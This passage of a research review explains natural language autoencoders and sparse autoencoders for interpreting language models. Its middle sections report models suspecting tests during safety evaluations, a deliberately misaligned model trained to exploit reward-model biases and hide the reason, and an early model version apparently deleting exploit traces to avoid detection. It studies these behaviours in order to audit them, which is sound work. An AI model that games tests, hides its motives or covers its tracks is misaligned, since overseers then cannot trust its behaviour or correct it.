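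The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = R(edited) − R(original). They scaled this direction to α times the length of the model's real activation at the line break, and added it to that activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5 or above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

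One weakness of this experiment is that the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the added direction may just make the model more likely to mention mice. Another test avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised. The resulting direction produced odd numbers more often than a random direction did, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not recur on Anthropic's public service.

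Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a change in behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the whole description was accurate. The rabbit description also included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which had nothing to do with the prompt.

### Invented claims

Claims like the one about the white jacket are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the input text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64 per cent of claims about themes, 28 per cent of claims about named people or things, and 24 per cent of claims about details. The false claims were usually close to correct. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific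 source that the passage doesn't mention.

Later work on open models found that training made these errors more common. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, trained an NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the share of plausible claims, meaning those true of the text, fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end. Training might have been expected to reduce the errors, because in the earlier work deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

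They also changed the warm start to see how much depends on it. In one version, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies takes up space without helping the reconstructor. In another version, they told Claude to make every statement false:

| Warm start | Explained variance after warm start | Explained variance at the end | Plausible claims at the end |
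|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, but the one with the ordinary warm start makes about ten times as many plausible claims. Explained variance therefore can't show whether a description is true. One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the final word correctly, even when it invented everything else. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token still reached an explained variance of 0.67. The other paragraphs, which a reader would probably find more interesting, may add very little to the score.

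*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that when NLAs were retrained for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76 and 93 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This is a strict measure, because a claim that correctly described information in the activation would still count as unsupported if the text did not imply it. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

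Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that some kinds of information don't lower the loss. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left average to zero. Whatever direction the reconstructor outputs, its expected squared error is 2, the same as with no description, so the verbaliser gets no reward for this true and useful information.

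Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" indicates that the original pointed right, so the verbaliser gets credit for including it. For Gemma 3 12B, 61 per cent of claims were unsupported with Flow-NLA, compared with 78 per cent with the usual method, and the descriptions were about equally useful.

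Penalising false claims directly can make descriptions vague, as happened when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training. For a notice about a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA wrongly named two universities, while the one rewarded for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only in a short final phase of training made claims more accurate with much less vagueness.

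Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs across neighbouring tokens, since true claims recur more often. They also consider it an advantage that their method, unlike an activation oracle, needs no question. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent in either direction, and a leading question could prompt the oracle to make up an answer based on it.

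### Does the model suspect a test?

A verbaliser's claims about the input can be checked against the input, but there is no such check for its claims about what a model is thinking, which are the main reason for wanting a verbaliser. Anthropic's most important example is evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and said nothing about a test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

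Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each response, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the response as aware if a grading model found suspicion of a test in any of them.

- **Tests and real use.** The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 26 per cent on a coding benchmark, 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions, and under 1 per cent on ordinary conversations with users.
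- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction from the difference between prompts that did and did not mention testing. Adding it raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **Realistic rewording.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

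These results fit the claim that the descriptions track the model's suspicion, but a simpler explanation is also possible. The verbaliser could be recovering the topic of an exam question and adding its own guess that the text came from a benchmark, which would also raise the rates on evaluations and lower them after a realistic rewrite. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the verbaliser receives a single activation, not the whole text, but they call that speculation. They recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. On the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss the relevant passage.

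### Auditing a model with a planted motive

A more practical test is whether NLAs help an investigator find something known to be in a model. Anthropic ran this test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal the reason. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because, according to the documents, reward models give those recipes higher scores.

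An automated investigator running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and use tools. It won if it found the common cause of the odd behaviour.

| Training data the investigator could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | 12–15% |
| All stages of training | Lower | Higher |
| Only the early stage, with the invented documents | Search works well by itself | No improvement |

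SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions. Both the SAE and the NLA had trained on general text without the invented documents, which matters when comparing this result with earlier audits. However, the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained traces of the documents. The NLA also had to read the right layer; NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model.

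A win rate of 12 to 15 per cent is low, but it is several times the rate without an NLA, and the investigator had no other way to find the answer. NLAs also helped in independent work on planted secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gave an NLA the difference between each taboo model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most of the taboo models.

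Ordinary behaviour seems to be harder. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected responses to real prompts and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function that picks random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 in 30. The researchers then asked an investigating model to predict, from the transcript, which edits would change the behaviour. Giving it an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE did not improve its predictions.

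The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. A planted secret is easier to notice because it doesn't fit the rest of the conversation, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt alongside many other possible causes. The investigator could only read the activations, not change them, so these results don't count against using the tools together with interventions.

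Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they tested descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations against known answers. The descriptions revealed facts about a text's author, such as native language, that the model could not reliably report when asked. But the NLA's ability to detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. Some other scores, including one for describing how the model solved mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

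### Has the bottleneck moved?

A verbaliser produces a description for every activation, so nobody has to do the slow work of studying examples to name it. People still have to judge how good the descriptions are. For the evaluation-awareness study, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97 per cent of the time. For the audit, two of them graded 22 reports and adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. These exercises checked whether the graders interpreted the text correctly, but could not show that the text was true of the model.

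The researchers needed other methods to confirm what the NLA descriptions suggested. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct result of a calculation, 491, after a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, and a separate analysis with SAE latents agreed. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies in the original languages. This is probably the best evidence that NLAs can be useful in practice. However, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues report that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each of Anthropic's four published case studies from a description of the behaviour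 alone.

Researchers can also test an SAE latent's label once and then use it wherever the latent is active, whereas an NLA writes a new description for each activation, with new claims to check. At 500 tokens per description, describing a 2,000-token response at a single layer would produce a million tokens of text, and Anthropic considers it impractical to cover transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the number of descriptions by averaging neighbouring activations first. This helped to detect fabricated information that ran over several tokens, but it made the taboo models' secret words harder to find.

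The main difficulty is therefore now checking descriptions rather than producing them, and the claims that most need checking are the hardest to check. A language model can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but an auditor who already has the input learns little from such a claim. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, NLA descriptions suggested that an early version had deleted the traces of an exploit to avoid detection. To confirm a motive like that, an auditor needs evidence from outside the description, such as an intervention that changes the behaviour as expected if the model had that motive.

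## What would make an extracted feature the true one?

An accurate label doesn't show that a latent is the right unit for explaining the network. Suppose a latent is active on every picture of a red square and on nothing else, so the label "red square" is correct. If the later layers respond to red things of any shape, the variable that explains the output is still "red". Whether "red square" is a true feature depends on what it has to be true of, and researchers give at least four different answers.

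### Four meanings of "true feature"

Some researchers call a feature true if it matches a factor that generated the data. This meaning comes from causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the hidden variables behind a set of observations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a method in this field succeeds if it recovers those variables apart from simple differences, such as in order or scale. This usually requires data in which the variables change separately. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, a method can recover their combination but neither one alone.

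Others mean a component that helps describe the activations compactly, which is roughly what an SAE's loss rewards. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, call these "features of the activations". They suggest defining them precisely as the components that describe the activations in the fewest bits.

They contrast these with "features of the model", the variables that the network's later computations use. To find them, one could draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line wherever one feature contributes to another, then choose the features that make the graph simplest. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, had already described the goal as finding the "variables in terms of which a neural network thinks". *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a similar definition, which requires a feature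 to predict a concept and to causally affect how that concept appears in the model's behaviour.

A true feature can also mean one that cannot be split any further. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if it does not break down into lower-dimensional features that are independent or that never occur together. An irreducible feature may need more than one direction. For example, if a network places the days of the week around a circle, each position has two coordinates. Knowing one leaves at most two possibilities for the other, so the coordinates are not independent, and the circle is a single two-dimensional feature.

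A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a program draws pictures by choosing a colour (red or blue) and, separately, a shape (square or circle). A network processes the pictures, and its later layers use only the colour.

| Latent | Did it generate the picture? | Is it in the sparsest description? | Do later layers use it? | Is it a smallest unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
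| Square | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Red square | No | Yes | No | No |

A dictionary with one latent for each of the four combinations of colour and shape needs only one active latent per picture, so the sparsest description includes "red square" as a feature. If the later layers responded only to red squares, "red square" would be the variable they use, even though it could still be split into "red" and "square".

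Part of the confusion arises because "feature" can mean either a direction in the activations or the property that the direction represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends borrowing philosophy's terms "vehicle" for the direction and "content" for the property. A label describes the content, so it can be right even if the network doesn't use that particular vehicle.

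For safety, the most important of the four is usually what the later layers use. Suppose an SAE trained on transcripts of strategy games returns a latent for strategic deception, but the network produces deception through a broader variable for power relations. A monitor on that latent would work well on the games but could miss deception elsewhere.

### Patterns that the network ignores

Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that methods which study one layer in isolation will probably find features of the activations rather than features of the model. One reason is that activations are transformed inputs, so they can retain patterns from the inputs that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network adds two numbers, x and y, and y happens to equal x² in every example. The activations lie along a curve, and an SAE might return a latent for each stretch of it. But the network would add 2 and 7 just as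 well as 2 and 4, so its computation doesn't depend on the curve.

Real text has far more regularities than a network of limited size can use. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that fully understanding the activations could be much harder than understanding the network. They also report that the latents an SAE returns depend heavily on the data used to train it. Some dependence is harmless, because an SAE can't find a feature that never occurs in its data. The dependence is worrying when an SAE returns a latent for a regularity in its data that the model doesn't use. For example, if a language model's training data excluded Wikipedia, training would not have pushed it to reserve a direction for Wikipedia's citation format, yet an SAE trained on that model's activations over Wikipedia pages might still return a latent for it.

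Researchers can check for this by randomising the network's weights and training another SAE on its activations. Any features this SAE extracts must come from the data or the network's design, since the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that label scores don't separate trained networks from random ones, so the scores are not much help here.

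### A curve divided in different places

An SAE may also find something the network uses but divide it up differently than the network does. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine activations lying along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents can approximate the curve by giving each latent a short segment. But the network may treat the same curve as 100 directions, spaced far apart along most of it and close together on a few stretches that matter more for the output. A few latents might closely match the network's directions, but most would not. The activations alone don't show where precision matters, because that depends on the later layers.

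SAEs divide curves in this way. In GPT-2 small, an SAE trained on the activations that enter the first layer returns a set of latents for the position of a token in the text. This shows that an SAE will produce segments if there is a curve, but not that GPT-2 divides the curve differently.

The number of pieces also depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a large dictionary that has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the general category may be what affects the model's behaviour. Latents can also be too coarse. The same paper describes evidence that many are approximately mixtures of a few simpler "meta-latents".

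### "Red square", or "red" and "square"?

Sparsity can favour the wrong features. Suppose a model's later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" (the factored code), or one latent for each combination, such as "red square" (the composed code). Both can rebuild every activation perfectly. Each picture has one colour and one shape, so it activates two latents in the factored code (L0 = 2) but only one in the composed code (L0 = 1). Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore expect the SAE to learn the combinations.

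They doubt that adjusting the sparsity penalty would help, and a calculation with the L1 penalty supports this. Suppose the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each is present with strength 1. The factored code uses both directions, so its penalty is 2λ. The composed code uses only the direction halfway between them, with strength √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ, which is lower for any positive λ.

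Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations, though. Suppose two factors have nine possible elements each, and k elements of each are present at once. If every combination present activates its own latent, the composed code has k × k active latents and the factored code has k + k.

| Elements present per factor | L0 of the composed code (81 latents) | L0 of the factored code (18 latents) | Sparser code |
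|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Composed |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | Factored |

Chughtai and Bushnaq gave the case of three elements in reply to a commenter who suggested that SAEs can do more than find combinations. A well-tuned SAE would learn the factored code there, but the network could still be using the 81 combinations, perhaps because they are more convenient for a later step. L0 can't show which code the network uses, because that depends on what the network computes next, whereas the relative sparsity of the two codes depends on how many elements occur together.

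Another commenter objected that a researcher could notice from the activations alone that colour and shape vary separately, and could choose the factored code for that reason. The reply was that the network may not use this structure, even though it is present in the activations.

### Directions left over from a calculation

Most functions need several neurons, and the network may use only one combination of their outputs. Chughtai and Bushnaq illustrate this with an MLP that approximates x² using ten neurons, but three are enough to show the problem. Let the neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and let the next matrix combine them like this:

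x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

For x = 3, the neurons output (3, 2, 1) and the result is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The formula is exact at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and close in between.

The activations have three dimensions, but the output depends only on their component along (1, 2, 2). Moving an activation along (2, −1, 0), for example, doesn't change the output. The direction (1, 2, 2) comes from the matrix after the neurons, so it can't be found from the activations alone. If the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, the first direction that PCA returns is proportional to about (1, 0.74, 0.33). This direction is about 36 degrees away from (1, 2, 2) and gives the most weight to the first neuron, which the network weights least.

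In such a small network, a researcher could look at the next matrix. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore describe a larger case, an MLP with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions. Each function uses ten neurons, so each neuron contributes to 20 functions on average. Each function has its own ten-dimensional region of the activation space, and these regions overlap. Perhaps only one direction in each region matters later in the network. An SAE would return many directions from these regions, and they would probably look meaningful because they would tend to be active when the network performs a particular subtask. A researcher might notice the mistake only after trying to trace how the latents affect the next layer and finding a tangle of connections.

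One commenter thought this was less serious, since the leftover latents would at least be active when the network needed x², and a researcher could find x² in the later computation. The example doesn't show whether real dictionaries contain many such leftovers, which is an empirical question.

### Can interventions identify the network's features?

Several commenters proposed testing a candidate feature by changing it inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected. This works well for ruling out patterns the network doesn't use. In the network that adds x and y, moving an activation off the curve would produce a different sum, which shows that the curve plays no role in the computation.

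Steering is a less effective test when a latent overlaps with something the network does use. In the x² example, adding one unit along the direction the network reads raises the output by 3. Adding one unit along PCA's direction raises it by about 2.4, so a researcher who tested only PCA's direction would see a large effect and might conclude that it was the right one. According to an answer in the same discussion, steering gives some evidence that a feature has causal effects, but it is hard to tell a true feature from a direction that is merely similar to it.

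Replacing a feature with a similar one can be a better test than switching it off. If the later layers use only colour, switching off "red square" still changes the output, because it removes the red. Replacing it with "red circle" keeps the red and changes only the shape, so if the output stays the same, the shape was irrelevant.

An intervention can even create an effect that normally isn't there. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) shows that replacing part of an activation can produce the intended change in the model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway that the network doesn't normally use for the task. The experiment then appears to confirm a feature that has no part in the usual computation.

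According to Joshi and colleagues, SAE training shows that a sparse set of components reconstructs the activations well, but not that it is the only such set. An intervention shows that changing a component affects the output on the prompts tested. Neither identifies a single explanation, only an equivalence class, meaning all the explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare these explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which can't be told apart by looking or weighing but can be with a magnet. Better interventions can likewise reduce the number of candidates, though they may never reduce it to one.

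Chughtai and Bushnaq also argue, more fundamentally, that if researchers need information about later computations to find the network's features, then studying each layer in isolation has not worked. They see three ways to include that information: guessing the structure of the computation in advance, using several layers at once, and decomposing the weights. Guessing correctly is hard without already understanding the network.

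A commenter showed that using several layers isn't enough by itself, because a crosscoder can share the weaknesses of an SAE. Suppose an MLP only rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve. A crosscoder trained on the activations before and after the MLP could cut the curve into segments, because the curve appears in both. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each activation, contain more of the relevant information. In the x² example, the gradient is a multiple of (1, 2, 2) whenever the approximation is used, so it gives the right direction.

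### Is a readable dictionary enough?

Some commenters thought Chughtai and Bushnaq were asking for too much. On this view, a network doesn't work with human concepts, and a dictionary is meant to translate its activations into terms that people understand. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover every red thing in the example, so a researcher can add up their effects to get the effect of "red". Such a dictionary is still much better than having no idea what the network represents.

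The answer was that the same defence applies to neurons. Neurons describe the activations with no reconstruction error, and any feature that is a direction is some combination of them. A researcher could in principle work out all the network's features from the neurons by studying what later layers do with them, but a decomposition is supposed to do that work. The commenter replied that people can't read neurons, and that a readable dictionary would be valuable even with extra, confusing latents, although it was not clear that SAEs provide one.

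Both sides have a point, because they use dictionaries for different purposes. The features "red square" and "red circle" are good enough for finding out whether information about colour is present. But if we want to predict how the network will respond to a red triangle, it matters whether the later layers use "red" or the two combinations.

Another commenter defended studying activations, arguing that judging safety requires knowing what a network's variables refer to in the world, which the weights alone don't show. This is a good reason to keep studying activations, but not to study them in isolation.

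Several readers accepted the examples but thought the title overstated the case. The examples show how a decomposition could fail, but not how often it does. The various decompositions of a layer may also be closely related, in which case finding any one of them would be a step towards the network's own. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and pointed out that the wording in the title is "may be doomed", not "is doomed".

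### Is there a complete list of features to find?

All of this assumes that the network has a definite set of features. Bushnaq uses examples about animals to show how an SAE could miss that set, and why it might not exist. In the simpler example, a model draws animals. Its first thirty layers convert a request such as "draw me a giraffe" into fifty numbers for properties such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use those numbers to draw. An SAE trained on the later layers might return latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But those layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the model would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

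Every animal has some size and some degree of furriness, so these properties aren't sparse, and an SAE is biased against them. One reply was that a language model does many different tasks but only a few at a time, so properties that are always active within one task are still rare overall. An SAE's dictionary is also limited in size. It may learn fifty latents that are active together whenever the model draws an animal, rather than a thousand latents for individual animals, because that leaves more space for other tasks. This makes the giraffe problem less likely in a language model, but a large enough dictionary could still have room for the thousand animals.

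In Bushnaq's second example, some parts of a model use the animals and others use the properties. The model represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space, and each animal's direction is a combination of fifty property directions. One part of the model looks up facts about elephants. Another uses furriness to work out whether someone with an allergy might have a problem. Both sets of directions are features of the model, but an activation a is already the full sum of either set:

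a = sum over animals = sum over properties

Adding both sums gives 2a instead of a. Halving all the strengths corrects the total, but they then no longer match the values that later parts of the model read. A part that reads "elephant" would appear to get half its input from the elephant latent and half from the fifty properties. A dictionary of only properties makes the lookup of elephant facts seem to depend on fifty variables, while a dictionary of only animals can connect the part that reads size to a thousand animal latents.

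Some readers objected that if an elephant is only a combination of properties, the model has no separate concept of an elephant. Bushnaq answered that some combinations are special because parts of the model read them specifically, and that a description using only the properties would miss this. If that is right, a layer can have many true features, meaning variables that later computations use, without any single dictionary containing them all with the right values.

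In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions whether features are all there is to find. He distinguishes two versions of the idea that networks represent things as directions. The weak version is that they represent some things this way, and it has considerable support. The strong version is that the whole computation consists of operations on such directions. Much SAE research also assumes that people can understand what each direction means in isolation. If the strong version and this assumption were both true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network, and developers could check its safety by going through the entries.

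One problem is that concepts have no natural size. "Dog" may be a simple concept or a combination of breeds, and a larger dictionary can always divide it further. At the extreme, an SAE could have one latent for every piece of data, which would let it reconstruct everything without explaining anything. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges character who gives every number its own name and can't see why that is the opposite of a number system.

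Some useful variables may also not correspond to anything in the text. A computer program that repeats a step often keeps a count of the repetitions. If a network had a similar internal counter, an explainer given only the inputs and outputs would struggle to label it, although someone who understood the whole procedure would find it simple.

The more fundamental objection is that a system can act on something without representing it anywhere in particular. Smith takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, the chess program AlphaZero might prefer a move because a search through many possible continuations gave it a better expected result. The program has a variable for its choice but may not have one for the reason, which lies in the search as a whole. Similarly, many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their descendants, but they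 do this through many separate behaviours, without representing the goal internally. If a model pursued a goal in this way, even a complete catalogue of its features could omit the goal.

Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, so the chess example shows only that tacit representation is possible. SAEs can still be useful, because a latent can reveal that a model represents something worrying. The objection is to concluding that a model is safe because the catalogue contains nothing worrying.

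Some evidence already counts against the simplest form of the strong hypothesis, in which every feature is one direction. Engels and colleagues found multi-dimensional features, which don't fit it, and Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2024 that this work had shown them some of their own writing on the subject was unclear. A broader definition of "feature" can include these cases, but each broadening makes the hypothesis harder to test. If the strong hypothesis were right, we would also expect a good method to return the same list of features each time, but SAEs don't reliably do this. Smith later wrote that the post should have been more confident and that the field had largely moved away from the strong view.

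Even a thorough analysis may not produce a final answer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a series of studies of small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects such as rotations. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023. The following year, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and gave a broader account that includes them. The survey lists as an open question whether such explanations have an objective ground truth. An experimenter who plants features in a network knows what a method should find, but nobody has such a reference for a network that somebody else trained on ordinary text.

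## Do extraction methods recover features that were planted?

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, but researchers can build artificial activations from features they choose. They assign each feature a direction and make each activation by picking a few features at random, giving each a strength, and adding up their directions weighted by strength. They then train an SAE on many of these activations and compare its decoder directions with the planted ones.

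The usual measure of a match is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A planted feature's score is its similarity to the closest decoder direction:

recovery(fᵢ) = largest value of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ) over all latents j

Researchers either average this score over the planted features or count the features that score above a cut-off such as 0.8. That cut-off is fairly loose, since it allows an extracted direction to be up to about 37 degrees from the planted one. PCA's direction in the x² example would pass, even though it is 36 degrees from the one the network reads. But random directions rarely match this well in high dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature typically has a similarity of only about 0.34.

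### Early success in a favourable setting

In a preliminary report for Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge found that a basic SAE with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all the planted features. They were slightly surprised, because they had thought it might find directions that rebuilt the vectors well but weren't the planted ones. This early result encouraged work on SAEs, and Sharkey later co-wrote Huben and colleagues' paper, which applied SAEs to language models.

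The artificial data was realistic in that some features were more common than others and their occurrences were correlated. The setting was easy in other ways, because there were only twice as many features as dimensions and the SAE had at least as many latents as features. The researchers also knew the true features, so they could use them to find a good sparsity penalty. With too weak a penalty, the SAE rebuilt the vectors well but recovered the features poorly. When Conjecture tried the method on a small language model, the results looked different enough from those on the artificial data to need further experiments.

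### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test, with 32 times as many features as dimensions. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active in each vector. The features were independent of one another. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

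The four SAE designs compared were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents active for each input. BatchTopK lets that number vary between inputs but keeps the average across a batch at 20. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains increasingly large groups, from the first few latents to the full dictionary, so that each group can reconstruct the activation by itself.

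In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. In the other, the most common features were active in about 6 per cent of the vectors and the rarest in about 3 in a million, which is closer to the long tail of rare latents in real SAEs.

| Feature frequencies | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by the other three | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.9% | Almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) | About 0.67 for the other three |
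| Very unequal | 43% | 7–9% | 0.71 for all four |

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its limit applies to each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They doubt the advantage carries over to language models, where TopK SAEs scored little better than versions with some components fixed at random values.

### How reconstruction can succeed without recovery

When some features occur much more often than others, the rare ones hardly affect the reconstruction. Given the range of frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the rarest half for less than 1 per cent. An SAE could miss the rarest half and still have an explained variance above 0.99 if it reconstructed the rest perfectly.

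An SAE may also use latents for combinations of common features. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, gives an example with three features and three latents. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, the SAE may use its third latent for the pair and have none for feature 3. Suppose the feature directions are at right angles, all strengths are 1 and the L1 penalty has a weight of 0.1. A latent for the pair lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the two features occur together, while having no latent for feature 3 raises it by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs. The pair therefore gets the latent if it occurs more than about 16 times as often as feature 3. In the unequal data above, the two most common features occur together by chance over 1,000 times as often as the rarest feature occurs.

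Neither explanation works when all features are equally common. But a large dictionary in a small space can rebuild nearly anything, even if all its directions are wrong. For a typical vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions has a similarity of about 0.34, so subtracting its contribution removes 0.34², or about 12 per cent, of the squared length. Doing this 20 times, each time choosing the direction closest to what is left, leaves 0.88²⁰, or about 8 per cent, so 20 directions chosen from a random dictionary would explain about 92 per cent of the variance. The encoder of an ordinary SAE can't search this thoroughly, but explaining 0.67 of the variance requires a much less thorough search.

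Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found this kind of failure in a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, in an SAE that does search step by step. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Many of the features form hierarchies, as "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal" do, and their occurrences are correlated. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time as in the calculation above, had the best explained variance of the five designs tested but recovered the features poorly. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between the planted directions, this design's explained variance rose and its recovery got worse.

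None of the designs recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well each latent detects its closest feature with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the latent's active inputs on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. So the activations contained the information in a simple form, but the SAEs extracted it imperfectly, partly because they had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. The researchers chose this shortage deliberately because they believe that SAEs for language models always have too few latents.

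It is not clear which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, and TopK came first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, and the two teams measured recovery differently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that recovery percentages from different tests are not on a common scale, because they depend on the artificial data, the design and the rule for matching directions.

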